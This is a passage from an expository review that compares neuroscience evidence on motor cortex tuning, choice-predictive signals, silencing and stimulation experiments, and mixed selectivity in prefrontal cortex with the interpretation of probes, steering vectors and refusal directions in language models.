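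The waiting period, when the population vector points towards the target but the arm does not move, is harder for the muscle account to explain. Todorov accepted that the equation holds only while cortex and muscles are active together. Before that, something in the spinal cord must keep the cortical activity from reaching the muscles. That is possible, but the model doesn't explain why the activity is there at all. In *Coding of movement in the motor cortex*, Georgopoulos and Carpenter (2015) continue to defend direction coding. They describe relating the activity to the hand's movement in space as a conceptual leap that later researchers have forgotten or overlooked. In their view, motor cortex multiplexes several movement parameters, or carries them together.

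### Neurons without a variable of their own

Eberhard Fetz had already doubted that researchers should look for a variable coded by each neuron. In a 1992 article, he complained that they usually selected neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and set aside the rest. The tests were also too narrow, since a neuron that codes direction should keep following it when the required force changes or the arm works in another part of space. In *Saving the baby* (1992), a reply to critics, Fetz observes that as researchers add such conditions, fewer neurons stay consistently related to any one parameter.

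Fetz studied neurons whose effect on particular muscles he could demonstrate by averaging muscle activity around each neuron's impulses. Even these neurons' firing patterns varied, and some patterns seemed wrong for the muscle the neuron influenced. Fetz suggests, based on simulated neural networks, that the wrong parts of several neurons' signals may cancel out, so a neuron that looks useless alone can still contribute to the group's output. Some of the neurons also tracked steady muscle force much better than the motor units that produce it. A motor unit is one nerve cell in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it controls. Each unit becomes active only above a threshold and soon reaches its maximum, so its activity is a poor guide to the total force. A researcher who looked for the best readout of force would therefore miss the mechanism that generates it.

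Fetz did not think stimulation or lesions would settle the matter, because they show at best the net effect of most of the affected cells. A steering vector has the same limitation, since it changes many coordinates at once and the researcher sees only the resulting text. He preferred to build artificial networks that perform the task, where researchers can trace what each unit does through its connections.

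Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), gave this scepticism a more definite form. In the older view, each neuron's rate is a function of outside variables such as the velocity of the hand. In theirs, the activity *r* of the whole population develops by a rule of its own:

d*r*/d*t* = *f*(*r*) + *u*,

where *u* is input from elsewhere. The current state largely determines the next one, and a neuron's apparent tuning is incidental.

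To look for such a rule, they recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys making between 27 and 108 types of reach. They reduced the activity to the six dimensions that held the most variation and searched there for rotation. In a plane, rotation follows the rule

d*x*₁/d*t* = −ω*x*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = ω*x*₁.

A point at (1, 0) moves towards (0, 1), then towards (−1, 0), staying the same distance from the centre. The matrix of such a rule is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Churchland and colleagues fitted a matrix of this kind to the data and found the plane where the rotation was strongest.

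The neural state rotated for one to one and a half cycles during each reach, although reaching is not a rhythmic movement. The rotation went in the same direction for all reaches, including those in opposite directions and those that curved in opposite ways. The state just before the movement determined where the rotation began. On average, the plane of rotation held 28 per cent of the variation. Simulated neurons tuned to velocity, matched to the recorded ones in number and noise, produced no consistent rotation, and neither did the recorded muscles. But Churchland and colleagues could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding two rotations of fixed frequency, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. A system of this kind could therefore drive muscles, whether or not the cortex does so directly.

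A neuron's preferences while the monkey prepared a reach had almost no correlation with its preferences during the reach. This is hard to explain if each neuron stands for one fixed direction. A decoder could still read the direction in both periods, because different reaches produce different population states, but it might need new weights when the movement starts.

The rotations do not fully explain motor cortex. Another group also found them when monkeys reached, but found them weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects. Critics have complained that the analysis hides which firing patterns produce the rotations. The comparison with artificial neurons covered only particular kinds of tuning, so it is much stronger evidence against simple velocity coding than against all theories in which neurons represent something.

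### Why brain-computer interfaces work anyway

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm. In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002) used the population vector of only about 18 neurons to let monkeys reach targets in a virtual three-dimensional space. Churchland and Cunningham (2015), who favour the dynamical view, note that almost all motor prostheses rely on models of velocity tuning. These devices require activity that varies reliably with the intended movement, which direction coding, muscle commands and a rotating population would all supply.

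The user can also correct the decoder's mistakes. With the three neurons from the earlier example, a monkey that aims at 30 degrees sees the cursor move at 16 degrees. If it aims at about 49 degrees instead, the cursor moves at 30. Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009) compared decoding algorithms in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop performance* and found that they differed less in live use than on recorded data. *Comparison of brain-computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control* likewise warns that a decoder that reconstructs recorded movements better may not give better control. A working prosthesis is therefore weak evidence even that its decoder is accurate, let alone for a theory of the cortex. A probe that monitors a language model usually gets no such correction, because the model does not receive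 the probe's score and adjust its activations to make the score right.

Learning can replace the original relation between a neuron and a movement. In *Direct control of paralysed muscles by cortical neurons*, Moritz, Perlmutter and Fetz (2008) numbed the nerves to the wrist muscles of two monkeys, then let the firing rate of a single neuron control electrical stimulation of those muscles. For one neuron, the current was 0.4 milliamperes for every impulse per second above 16, up to 10 milliamperes. The monkeys gained control with 44 of the 45 neurons tried. On average they hit 4 targets per minute at the start and 14 at their best, after practice sessions of about an hour.

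Before the nerve block, Moritz and colleagues had measured how strongly many of the neurons were tuned to the direction of wrist force. When the monkeys first used a neuron to move a cursor, tuning explained 33 per cent of the differences in performance. For their best performance with the muscle stimulator, it explained 3 per cent, which was indistinguishable from zero. Using one untuned neuron, a monkey hit 18.5 targets per minute. The monkeys did just as well when the rule was reversed, so that slower firing gave more current. Here the experimenters had made the neuron's activity control the wrist, and its earlier tuning barely predicted how well it could do so.

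### What the decoder licenses

If a decoder can predict arm direction from recorded neurons, their activity contains information about direction under the conditions tested. A successful probe supports the same limited conclusion about a language model's activations. That is enough to build a device, but it doesn't establish that the neurons encode direction or that the spinal cord uses the information about direction in their activity.

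Even the claim about information needs care because, as Glaser and colleagues point out, some decoders have assumptions about the answer built in. A Kalman filter, for example, assumes that movements change smoothly, so its output reflects that assumption as well as the neurons' activity. They also recommend comparing any decoder based on a theory with the best flexible decoder available. If the population vector did much worse than a neural network on the same recordings, the theory of cosine-tuned neurons would be missing something important. If the two did equally well, Sanger's argument would still apply, and joint angles might be just as easy to read from the neurons.

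Finding out which variable is encoded requires an experiment in which the variables don't change together. In arm studies, the experimenter can add a load so that the hand moves in one direction while the muscles pull in another. For a refusal probe, the equivalent is to test it on other kinds of refusal.

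## Monkeys and mice making decisions: signals that predict a choice without causing it

Adding a load to the arm can show which variable a motor cortex neuron follows, but not whether the monkey would move differently without that neuron. To test this, neuroscientists silence neurons with a drug or a laser and watch what the animal does. They have often done this during simple decisions, in which a monkey or mouse looks at a picture and reports what it saw. Activity in many brain areas predicts the report before the animal makes it, but silencing some of these areas has little or no effect on the decision.

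### Choice probability

In the standard monkey task, dots or small striped patches move on a screen, but only some of them move in the same direction. The monkey reports the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Researchers have mostly studied two brain areas during this task. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion, and each fires fastest for one direction. Each neuron in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fires before eye movements to a particular place. If the motion favours a target in that place, the neuron's firing climbs while the monkey watches, and it climbs faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence, so many researchers came to think LIP adds up the signals from MT until the monkey can decide.

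Activity in both areas predicts the choice even when the picture can't be used to predict it. Urai and Murphy (2016) recount in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network* that Britten and colleagues first described this in MT, where a neuron's firing rate predicted the monkey's choice across repeats of the same picture. The usual measure is choice probability. To calculate it, a researcher takes trials with the same picture and sorts them by the monkey's choice. Choice probability is the chance that a random trial ending in the neuron's preferred choice has more impulses than a random trial ending in the other. This is the AUROC, so 0.5 means the firing predicts the choice no better than guessing.

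Researchers hold the stimulus fixed because monkeys usually answer correctly, so a neuron that merely responded to rightward motion would otherwise seem to predict rightward choices. Language models have no exact equivalent of this measure, because the same prompt gives the same activations each time and chance enters only when the model picks the next token. The closest substitute is a set of very similar requests, some of which the model refuses.

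Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from 157 MT neurons and 200 LIP neurons in two monkeys. The mean choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. The two figures aren't quite comparable. The researchers counted impulses in MT during the second or so of motion, but in LIP they used a 400-millisecond window that ended 100 milliseconds before the eye movement, when the monkey may already have decided.

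Even with identical windows, the higher figure would not mean that the decision depends more on LIP. Suppose a monkey chooses according to whether the sum of 100 equally weighted neurons is above or below a threshold that it exceeds half the time, and each neuron has its own independent, normally distributed noise. Each neuron then has a correlation ρ of 0.1 with the sum, and its choice probability is

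½ + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2),

which is about 0.545. Now add a neuron that receives a noisy copy of the sum and sends nothing onwards. If its correlation with the sum is 0.44, its choice probability is 0.70. Silencing the hundred neurons would leave the monkey guessing, while silencing the one with the copy would change nothing. Shared noise complicates matters further, because a neuron with no influence can then predict the choice simply by fluctuating along with neurons that have some.

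### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops nerve cells from firing but spares fibres that only pass through. They injected it where they had found the most neurons with the typical responses, and electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the cells had gone quiet. They estimated that each injection silenced a region at least 2.5 millimetres in radius. They summarised the monkey's choices in each session with the curve

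*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − α))),

where *P* is the probability of choosing one of the targets and *x* is the strength of motion towards it. The number α measures bias towards either target, and β measures sensitivity, or how steeply the choices depend on the motion.

Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5 per cent on average over six sessions. For an unbiased monkey, that would lower accuracy from 90 per cent to about 67 per cent. Performance recovered when the moving patches appeared in a part of the visual field the silenced region did not serve, so drowsiness alone does not explain the drop. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7 per cent over 21 sessions, which would lower accuracy from 90 per cent to 89 per cent. Neither that change nor any bias in the monkeys' choices was statistically significant.

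This null result would mean little if the drug had not affected LIP, so Katz and colleagues gave the monkeys a second task in every LIP session. Two targets flashed, one on each side of the screen, and after a delay the monkey looked at where either one had been. Each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite side of the visual field. Silencing LIP in one half made the monkeys choose the target on the opposite side 8.88 per cent less often and made their eye movements to that side less accurate. The injections had therefore reached tissue that influences where a monkey looks.

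This control makes the null result much more convincing, though a dose that disturbs one behaviour could still be too small to disturb another. Katz and colleagues also ran six further sessions to check whether LIP in the other half of the brain was compensating. They placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, and again found no clear change.

### Deficits that disappear

Other areas may have compensated for LIP while it was silenced, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found evidence for this in the first trials after silencing. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three of the monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth received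 a different drug, to which a virus had made its neurons sensitive.

In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. In the monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. The neurons stayed silent while the bias faded. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so their recovery on the trained task had not generalized.

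Sessions in the earlier experiment had a median length of 409 trials, so averaging could have hidden a brief deficit. But Katz and colleagues also tracked accuracy through the session with a moving window of 40 trials and saw no early dip. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier experiment did. They also suspect that the conspicuous moving patches in the earlier display discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. Both explanations seem possible, and nobody has tested them against each other.

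The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias against one side, similar to the one in the free-choice task, and they compare it to a change in the prior odds of each answer. The effect on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey. They argue that one should expect a bias, because the LIP on the other side still carries evidence for and against both answers. That is reasonable, but neither experiment found that losing LIP on one side reliably makes a monkey worse at judging the direction of motion.

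Redundancy makes such results hard to interpret. Suppose areas A and B both hold the running total, and a third area acts on whichever signal is stronger. A and B together drive every choice, but silencing either one alone changes nothing. Only silencing both would reveal their role. A null result from silencing one area therefore shows that the animal can do the task without it, under the conditions tested and after whatever time it had to adjust, but not that an intact brain ignores the area. A null result in LIP still counts against the claim that every decision has to pass through LIP.

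The brain can also adjust within a single trial. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons on a random half of trials. This biased choices against the neurons' preferred direction, but the effect weakened during each session and was largely absent when the motion and suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. So even though muscimol has a large effect in MT, the area can look unnecessary if a researcher silences only a small part of it and gives the animal time to adjust.

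A language model cannot adjust over hundreds of trials, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. But it may already hold a second copy of the information, as Siu and colleagues' results suggested for two of their four models. If removing a direction has no effect, it would be worth removing it at several layers at once before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction.

### Choice signals that come back from the decision

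A neuron's activity can predict a choice because the neuron receives signals about the decision from other brain areas. This is anatomically possible because areas that receive signals from visual cortex also send signals back to it. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, compared neurons in two brain areas while monkeys judged the direction of their own movement. Neurons in both areas seemed to have similar direction preferences, but these mainly reflected sensory input in one area and the monkey's choice in the other. A researcher who ignored the choices would have concluded that both areas encode self-motion in much the same way.

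Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*) looked for feedback by measuring choice probability before and after silencing the neurons under study with muscimol. Electrodes recorded from MT in two monkeys judging motion, and from V4, a visual area that responds to form, in two others judging shapes. The researchers analysed local field potentials, the voltage changes that an electrode picks up from many cells. These partly reflect signals arriving from other areas, so they continue after the local neurons stop firing. Silenced neurons can't influence a decision, so any choice signal that remains must have another source.

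Fast fluctuations, at 70 to 150 cycles per second, had an average choice probability of 0.521 before the injection and 0.501 after it, which is chance. For slower fluctuations, at 30 to 70 cycles per second, the average barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. Below 30 cycles per second, the results differed between monkeys and partly depended on the previous trial. In three of the four monkeys, activity before the picture appeared had a higher choice probability if the monkey had just missed a reward. Hou and colleagues suggest that reward history, or the internal state that follows from it, affects both the activity and the choice.

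The surviving signal may be feedback, or it may be noise shared with other visual areas that do contribute to the decision. Hou and colleagues add that feedback can itself contribute to a decision, so a signal from elsewhere may still be useful. Silencing made the monkeys worse at both tasks, which is better evidence for a causal role than the loss of the fast signal. Fast fluctuations closely follow local firing, so they would probably lose their link with the choice even if no other area used that firing.

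Researchers often use timing instead, assuming that feedback arrives late. For example, *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* (2020) reports that the choice signal rose late in the trial and lay along different directions of the population's activity from the stimulus signal. Similarly, *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023) describes choice-related activity in MT that was largest when the monkeys were not mainly relying on the stimulus. But timing does not always separate the sources. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, choice signals in all three frequency bands emerged about 101 to 116 milliseconds after the stimulus, with no reliable difference between them.

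The wider literature suggests that signals travel in both directions between sensory neurons and the areas that form the decision. *Reassessing Choice Probability* (Pletenev, Born and colleagues, 2026) combined 150 estimates from 59 studies of macaques. Neurons that were more sensitive to the stimulus tended to have higher choice probabilities, as expected if the brain relies on its most informative neurons. But choice probability also depended on how long the stimulus lasted, which is hard to explain if signals travel only from sensory neurons to the decision.

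Later layers of a language model cannot send signals back to earlier layers within a single token, but they can influence them at later tokens through the text, because the model reads each word it has written. A probe applied in the middle of a reply may therefore detect that a refusal has begun without finding anything that caused it. Applying the probe before the first word of the reply avoids this problem, but the probe could still detect a copy of the signal that the model doesn't use.

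### Pushing neurons instead of silencing them

Neuroscientists can also add activity with a small electric current. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews experiments in which Salzman and colleagues applied a current of 10 microamperes in MT. This made monkeys more likely to report the direction that the nearby neurons preferred. The effect was the same for easy and hard stimuli, as if extra motion had appeared on the screen. At 80 microamperes, the monkeys no longer favoured that direction and performed worse overall. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also removed the bias.

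Most MT neurons respond to direction and also to depth, based on binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, tested whether this matters when the monkey has to judge only direction. They stimulated 102 sites with strong direction preferences in three monkeys, and set the depth of the dots to suit each site. At one site with a weak preference for depth, stimulation had the same effect as making another 38.7 per cent of the dots move in the preferred direction. At another, with a strong preference for depth, it had no significant effect.

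This pattern held across sites in two of the monkeys. The strength of the depth preference explained 48 per cent of the variation in the effect in one and 27 per cent in the other. In one of these monkeys, later tests showed that current at depth-tuned sites biased judgements of depth, so the current reached neurons that could affect behaviour. DeAngelis and Newsome favour the explanation that these two monkeys had learned to rely on neurons with little preference for depth, since such neurons respond well whatever the depth of the dots. The third monkey used both kinds of site, and it needed less motion to judge the direction correctly. DeAngelis and Newsome could not rule out differences in wiring between the monkeys as another explanation.

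The effect of stimulation could also change at a single site. One group of neurons preferred dots slightly behind the point where the monkey was looking. When the dots were there, stimulation shifted the monkey's choices as much as if 17 per cent more dots had moved in the neurons' preferred direction. When DeAngelis and Newsome moved the dots well in front of that point, stimulation had no effect. When they moved the dots back, the shift returned to 17 per cent. A steering vector could likewise affect the reply in some contexts but not others, even though the researcher adds the same numbers each time. If so, its failure in one context would be weak evidence that it fails in others.

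### Why an artificial push can work

The current can change a judgement without copying normal activity. Fetsch and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which the brain subtracts the activity of MT neurons that prefer one direction from the activity of those that prefer the opposite direction. Suppose there are ten neurons of each kind, and real rightward motion adds one impulse to each "right" neuron and removes one from each "left" neuron. The difference rises by 20. Adding ten impulses to each of just two "right" neurons produces a quite different pattern but also raises the difference by 20, so an area that receives only the difference cannot distinguish the two.

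The same subtraction could explain why a strong current fails to bias the choice. If the current spreads and adds ten impulses to each of the twenty neurons, the increases in the two groups cancel out and the bias disappears. A very large steering vector could fail in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that stimulation produces unusual patterns of activity. Cicmil and Krug describe monkeys that learned to detect a weak current in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. As they improved, they became worse at detecting visual stimuli in the matching part of the visual field. Training them again on the visual stimuli reversed both changes. If the current had produced the same activity as a faint visual stimulus, practice with one should have helped with the other.

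LIP is a warning for research on refusal because its neurons pass both tests that researchers usually apply to a refusal direction. Their activity predicts the choice well, and Hanks and colleagues found that stimulating them biases monkeys towards the target those neurons represent, as Jeurissen and colleagues recount. Yet Katz and colleagues silenced the area without measurably affecting judgements of motion. They suggest that the stimulating current may have activated areas connected to LIP, so the stimulation result does not show where the decision forms. Fetsch and colleagues note that activating neurons tests whether their activity is sufficient for a behaviour, not whether it is necessary.

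### Choice signals across the mouse brain

Monkey experiments usually cover one or two brain areas at a time. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, has recorded across almost the whole mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports its data from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The recordings cover 279 brain areas and contain 621,733 units, some of which combine several neurons. In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre.

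A decoder could predict the direction of the turn from activity in many areas during the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. But mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials, so a decoder given only the patch's side would also predict most choices. The patch also appeared more often on one side for long stretches, and the mice learned to expect this. Meshulam and colleagues therefore compared trials that differed in the choice but not in the patch's side or in which side was more likely. About 4 per cent of neurons still distinguished left from right choices. These neurons were most common in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum. They say they cannot determine from their data what each brain system contributes to the decision.

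*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) had already combined recording and silencing in a similar task, though only in the upper surface of the cortex. The mice could turn the wheel left or right, or hold it still when no patch appeared, which separates the decision to move from the choice of direction. Activity across most of the surface predicted whether the mouse would move. No region predicted the direction in the imaging data, though recordings of individual neurons found a few that did.

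Zatka-Haas and colleagues then used a laser to silence 52 sites, one at a time. The table shows the proportion of neurons that carried each kind of signal, alongside the effect of silencing when patches of equal contrast appeared on both sides.

| Region | Neurons that respond to the patch | Neurons that predict movement | Neurons that predict direction | Change in choices of the side opposite the silenced site |
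|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | few, if any | −35% |
| Frontal cortex (secondary motor area) | 5.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% | −22% |
| Primary motor cortex | few, if any | 15.3% | 1.8% | no clear effect |
| Primary touch area | few, if any | 20.1% | 3.0% | no clear effect |

Across the cortex, the bias from silencing a site was proportional to how well its activity revealed the patch. But how well a site's activity predicted movement was unrelated to whether silencing it stopped the mouse from moving. Even with a stronger laser, silencing the motor and touch areas did not make the mice hold the wheel still more often. Silencing primary motor cortex did reduce the peak speed at which they turned the wheel by about 21 per cent, so the area seems to contribute to the movement itself.

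The timing also fits a sensory role. Brief pulses of light impaired performance when they silenced visual cortex around the time the patch appeared, and when they silenced frontal cortex slightly later. For each area, the latest pulses that impaired performance came close to the time when the area carried the most information about the patch.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues went a step further and predicted the effects of silencing from normal activity. Their model uses activity in the visual cortex (*V*) and the frontal cortex (*M*) on the left (L) and right (R) sides of the brain:

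ln [*P*(left) / *P*(no movement)] = α + *v*₁*V*_R + *v*₂*V*_L + *m*₁*M*_R + *m*₂*M*_L,

with a matching equation for right choices. They fitted the weights to sessions without any silencing. For visual cortex, *v*₁ was positive and *v*₂ negative, so activity on one side encouraged turns one way and discouraged turns the other way. Both frontal weights were positive, so activity on either side encouraged the mouse to move.

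They simulated silencing by setting the activity of one area to zero. The model then predicted that silencing visual cortex would cause more turns in the wrong direction, while silencing frontal cortex would mainly cause missed responses. A new silencing experiment gave similar results. This is much stronger evidence than a good decoder and a separate behavioural effect, because the weights that described normal choices also predicted what would happen without each area. Researchers could test a refusal probe in the same way, by using its score on ordinary requests to predict which refusals will disappear when they remove its direction.

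The silencing results are consistent with the brain-wide map, because the map's strongest choice signals were mostly below the cortex, where Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced nothing. They suspect that circuits in those deeper regions select the action. They also accept that other areas may have compensated for the silenced motor cortex, or that the signal to move may be spread so widely that silencing one site hardly weakens it. Silencing several areas at once would test both possibilities.

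The effect of silencing a brain area can also depend on the animal's strategy at the time. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed 54 mice that switched between following the evidence and favouring one side regardless of it. Silencing parts of the cortex tended to make the mice more biased when they were following the evidence and less biased when they were already favouring one side. Averaging over all trials could cancel these opposite effects and make an area look irrelevant even though it affected choices in both states.

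## Prefrontal neurons that respond to mixtures of variables

Most neurons in the decision experiments had a simple description, such as "fires fastest for rightward motion". Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that contributes to planning and following rules, have no such simple description. One may fire for a certain picture only if the picture came first in a sequence and the monkey expects a particular kind of test. Researchers used to concentrate on the prefrontal neurons they could describe easily. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued that the neurons that are hard to describe matter more, because they let a simple readout extract many more distinctions from the population.

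The recordings came from a memory task in which a monkey saw two pictures in succession and had to remember both, and their order, through a delay. In one version, the monkey then had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again. In the other, it had to pick out the two pictures in the right order. Four pictures give 12 ordered pairs, so the two versions made 24 conditions. The recordings covered a little over two hundred neurons, and the average activity in each condition was a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

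The dimensionality of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify them all. Points on a line have one dimension and points on a flat sheet have two, however many neurons a researcher records. Noise makes dimensionality hard to measure directly because it scatters the points in every direction. Rigotti and colleagues therefore estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways to label 24 conditions "yes" or "no" a linear readout could reproduce despite the noise. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, a 2014 review, explains that this number grows exponentially with dimensionality, so its logarithm can serve as the measure.

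Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify which pictures they had seen. The monkeys apparently still remembered the pictures, but their neurons no longer distinguished the different combinations. This is a correlation, like the choice signals in LIP, so it doesn't establish that the collapse caused the mistakes.

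### Reading whether two variables differ

The simplest example has two variables, *a* and *b*, each either −1 or 1. *a* could be which of two pictures came first, and *b* could be the version of the task. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to a sum of separate effects, such as *a* + *b*. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity responds to one variable differently depending on the other, as in the product *ab*.

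| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *ab* | Do *a* and *b* differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | no |

Suppose a population has three neurons, which respond to *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1. The third response follows from the other two, so the four conditions lie in a plane, and every linear readout gives a score of the form *pa* + *qb* + *c*. When *a* and *b* match, the two possible scores are *p* + *q* + *c* and −*p* − *q* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*. When they differ, the scores are *p* − *q* + *c* and −*p* + *q* + *c*, which also add up to 2*c*. A readout that identified the difference would need both "differ" scores to be higher than both "match" scores, which is impossible because the sums are equal. No linear readout can therefore distinguish whether *a* and *b* differ, a function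 known as "exclusive or", or XOR.

If the third neuron responds to *ab* instead, a linear readout can compute XOR by giving zero weight to the first two neurons and outputting "yes" when the third is negative. The four points now span three dimensions, so a linear readout can reproduce all 16 ways of labelling them. With the neuron for *a* + *b*, it could reproduce only 14, all except XOR and its reverse.

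A real neuron can supply the missing dimension without computing the product *ab* alone. For example, a neuron that fires only when *a* and *b* are both 1 has the response (1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*)/4, which contains *ab*.

A linear decoder can read many labels from a population of this kind, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, showed this by training a small artificial network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read all 35 splits almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer, although the network had learned to report only two of them. A probe for "1, 4, 6 or 7" would have succeeded, and a researcher might have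 concluded that the network had a concept for that group.

Language models seem to do something similar. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post, describes experiments that its author ran to refute a colleague's claim that a language model which linearly represents two features also linearly represents their XOR, even if it has no obvious use for it. The experiments supported the claim. A comment on the post suggests that such combinations are by-products of computing many features at once. If two features drive the same neuron and one has already brought it close to its maximum, the other can add little, so the neuron's response is not the sum of their separate effects.

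### Fitting in some conditions, testing in others

Extra dimensions can also make a decoder fail in conditions it has not seen. Bernardi and colleagues measure this with cross-condition generalisation, the accuracy of a decoder fitted in some conditions and tested in others. Researchers usually test a decoder on held-out trials from the same conditions it was fitted in.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives an example with coloured shapes. A researcher fits a decoder to tell red triangles from red circles, then tests it on blue triangles and circles. Let *a* be 1 for triangles and −1 for circles, and let *b* be 1 for red and −1 for blue. If one neuron responds to *a* and another to *b*, the red triangle is at (1, 1) and the red circle at (−1, 1). They differ only in the first coordinate, so the decoder relies on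 that coordinate and works equally well for blue shapes.

If a third neuron responds to the product *ab*, the red triangle is at (1, 1, 1) and the red circle at (−1, 1, −1), so the first and third neurons look equally informative about shape. A decoder that weights them equally gives each shape the score *a* + *ab*. For blue shapes, *ab* equals −*a*, so triangles and circles both score 0 and the decoder can only guess. The red shapes alone can't show that the third neuron's response to shape depends on colour.

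The result depends on how strongly the product neuron responds. If its response is *s* times *ab*, a decoder fitted to the difference between the red shapes has weights (1, 0, *s*), and a blue triangle scores 1 − *s*². Bernardi and colleagues also use a parallelism score, which compares coding directions across conditions. Here it is the cosine similarity between the triangle-minus-circle directions for red and for blue shapes.

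| Strength of the product neuron, *s* | Score of a blue triangle (should be positive) | Similarity of the red and blue directions | Can a linear readout report XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | yes, but noise disturbs it easily |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | −0.38 | yes |

At a strength of 0.5, the decoder generalises to blue shapes and XOR is still readable from the population. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of arrangements allow both. At a strength of 1.5, the decoder labels every blue shape wrongly, although it made no mistakes on red ones.

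They then looked for such arrangements in 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. The neurons were in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. The right action for every picture reversed without warning after 50 to 70 trials, which gave two contexts and eight conditions. After a reversal, the monkeys usually got the first picture wrong, but then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen in the new context. They had apparently learned that the four rules change together.

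If the eight conditions lay at the corners of a box, with context, reward and action as its three sides, a linear readout could separate them without error in only 7 of the 35 possible splits into two groups of four. In the recordings, decoders performed above chance on nearly all 35. After the picture appeared, their average accuracy was 0.88 or 0.89 in each area, higher than in the boxes that Bernardi and colleagues simulated to match the data's level of generalisation. But decoders generalised across conditions for only a few variables, mainly context, reward and action.

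The results for context in the two prefrontal areas best show why the extra test is needed, because accuracy in the usual test can be high whether an area has a shared code for context or a separate arrangement for each condition. Just before the picture appeared, a decoder read context from the anterior cingulate cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9 in the usual test and about 0.8 across conditions. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after the picture appeared, accuracy was also about 0.9 in the usual test but at chance across conditions.

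Bernardi and colleagues also report that generalisation for context fell when the monkeys made errors, while ordinary decoding did not fall significantly. This contrast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the two cortical areas the drops were nearly the same size and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as noisy. Generalisation fell by 0.069 and ordinary decoding by 0.063 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the figures were 0.065 and 0.053 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The drop in generalisation was clearly larger only in the hippocampus, at 0.107 against 0.069.

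*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity during movement preparation and made decoders generalise less well.

### From many dimensions to few as monkeys learn

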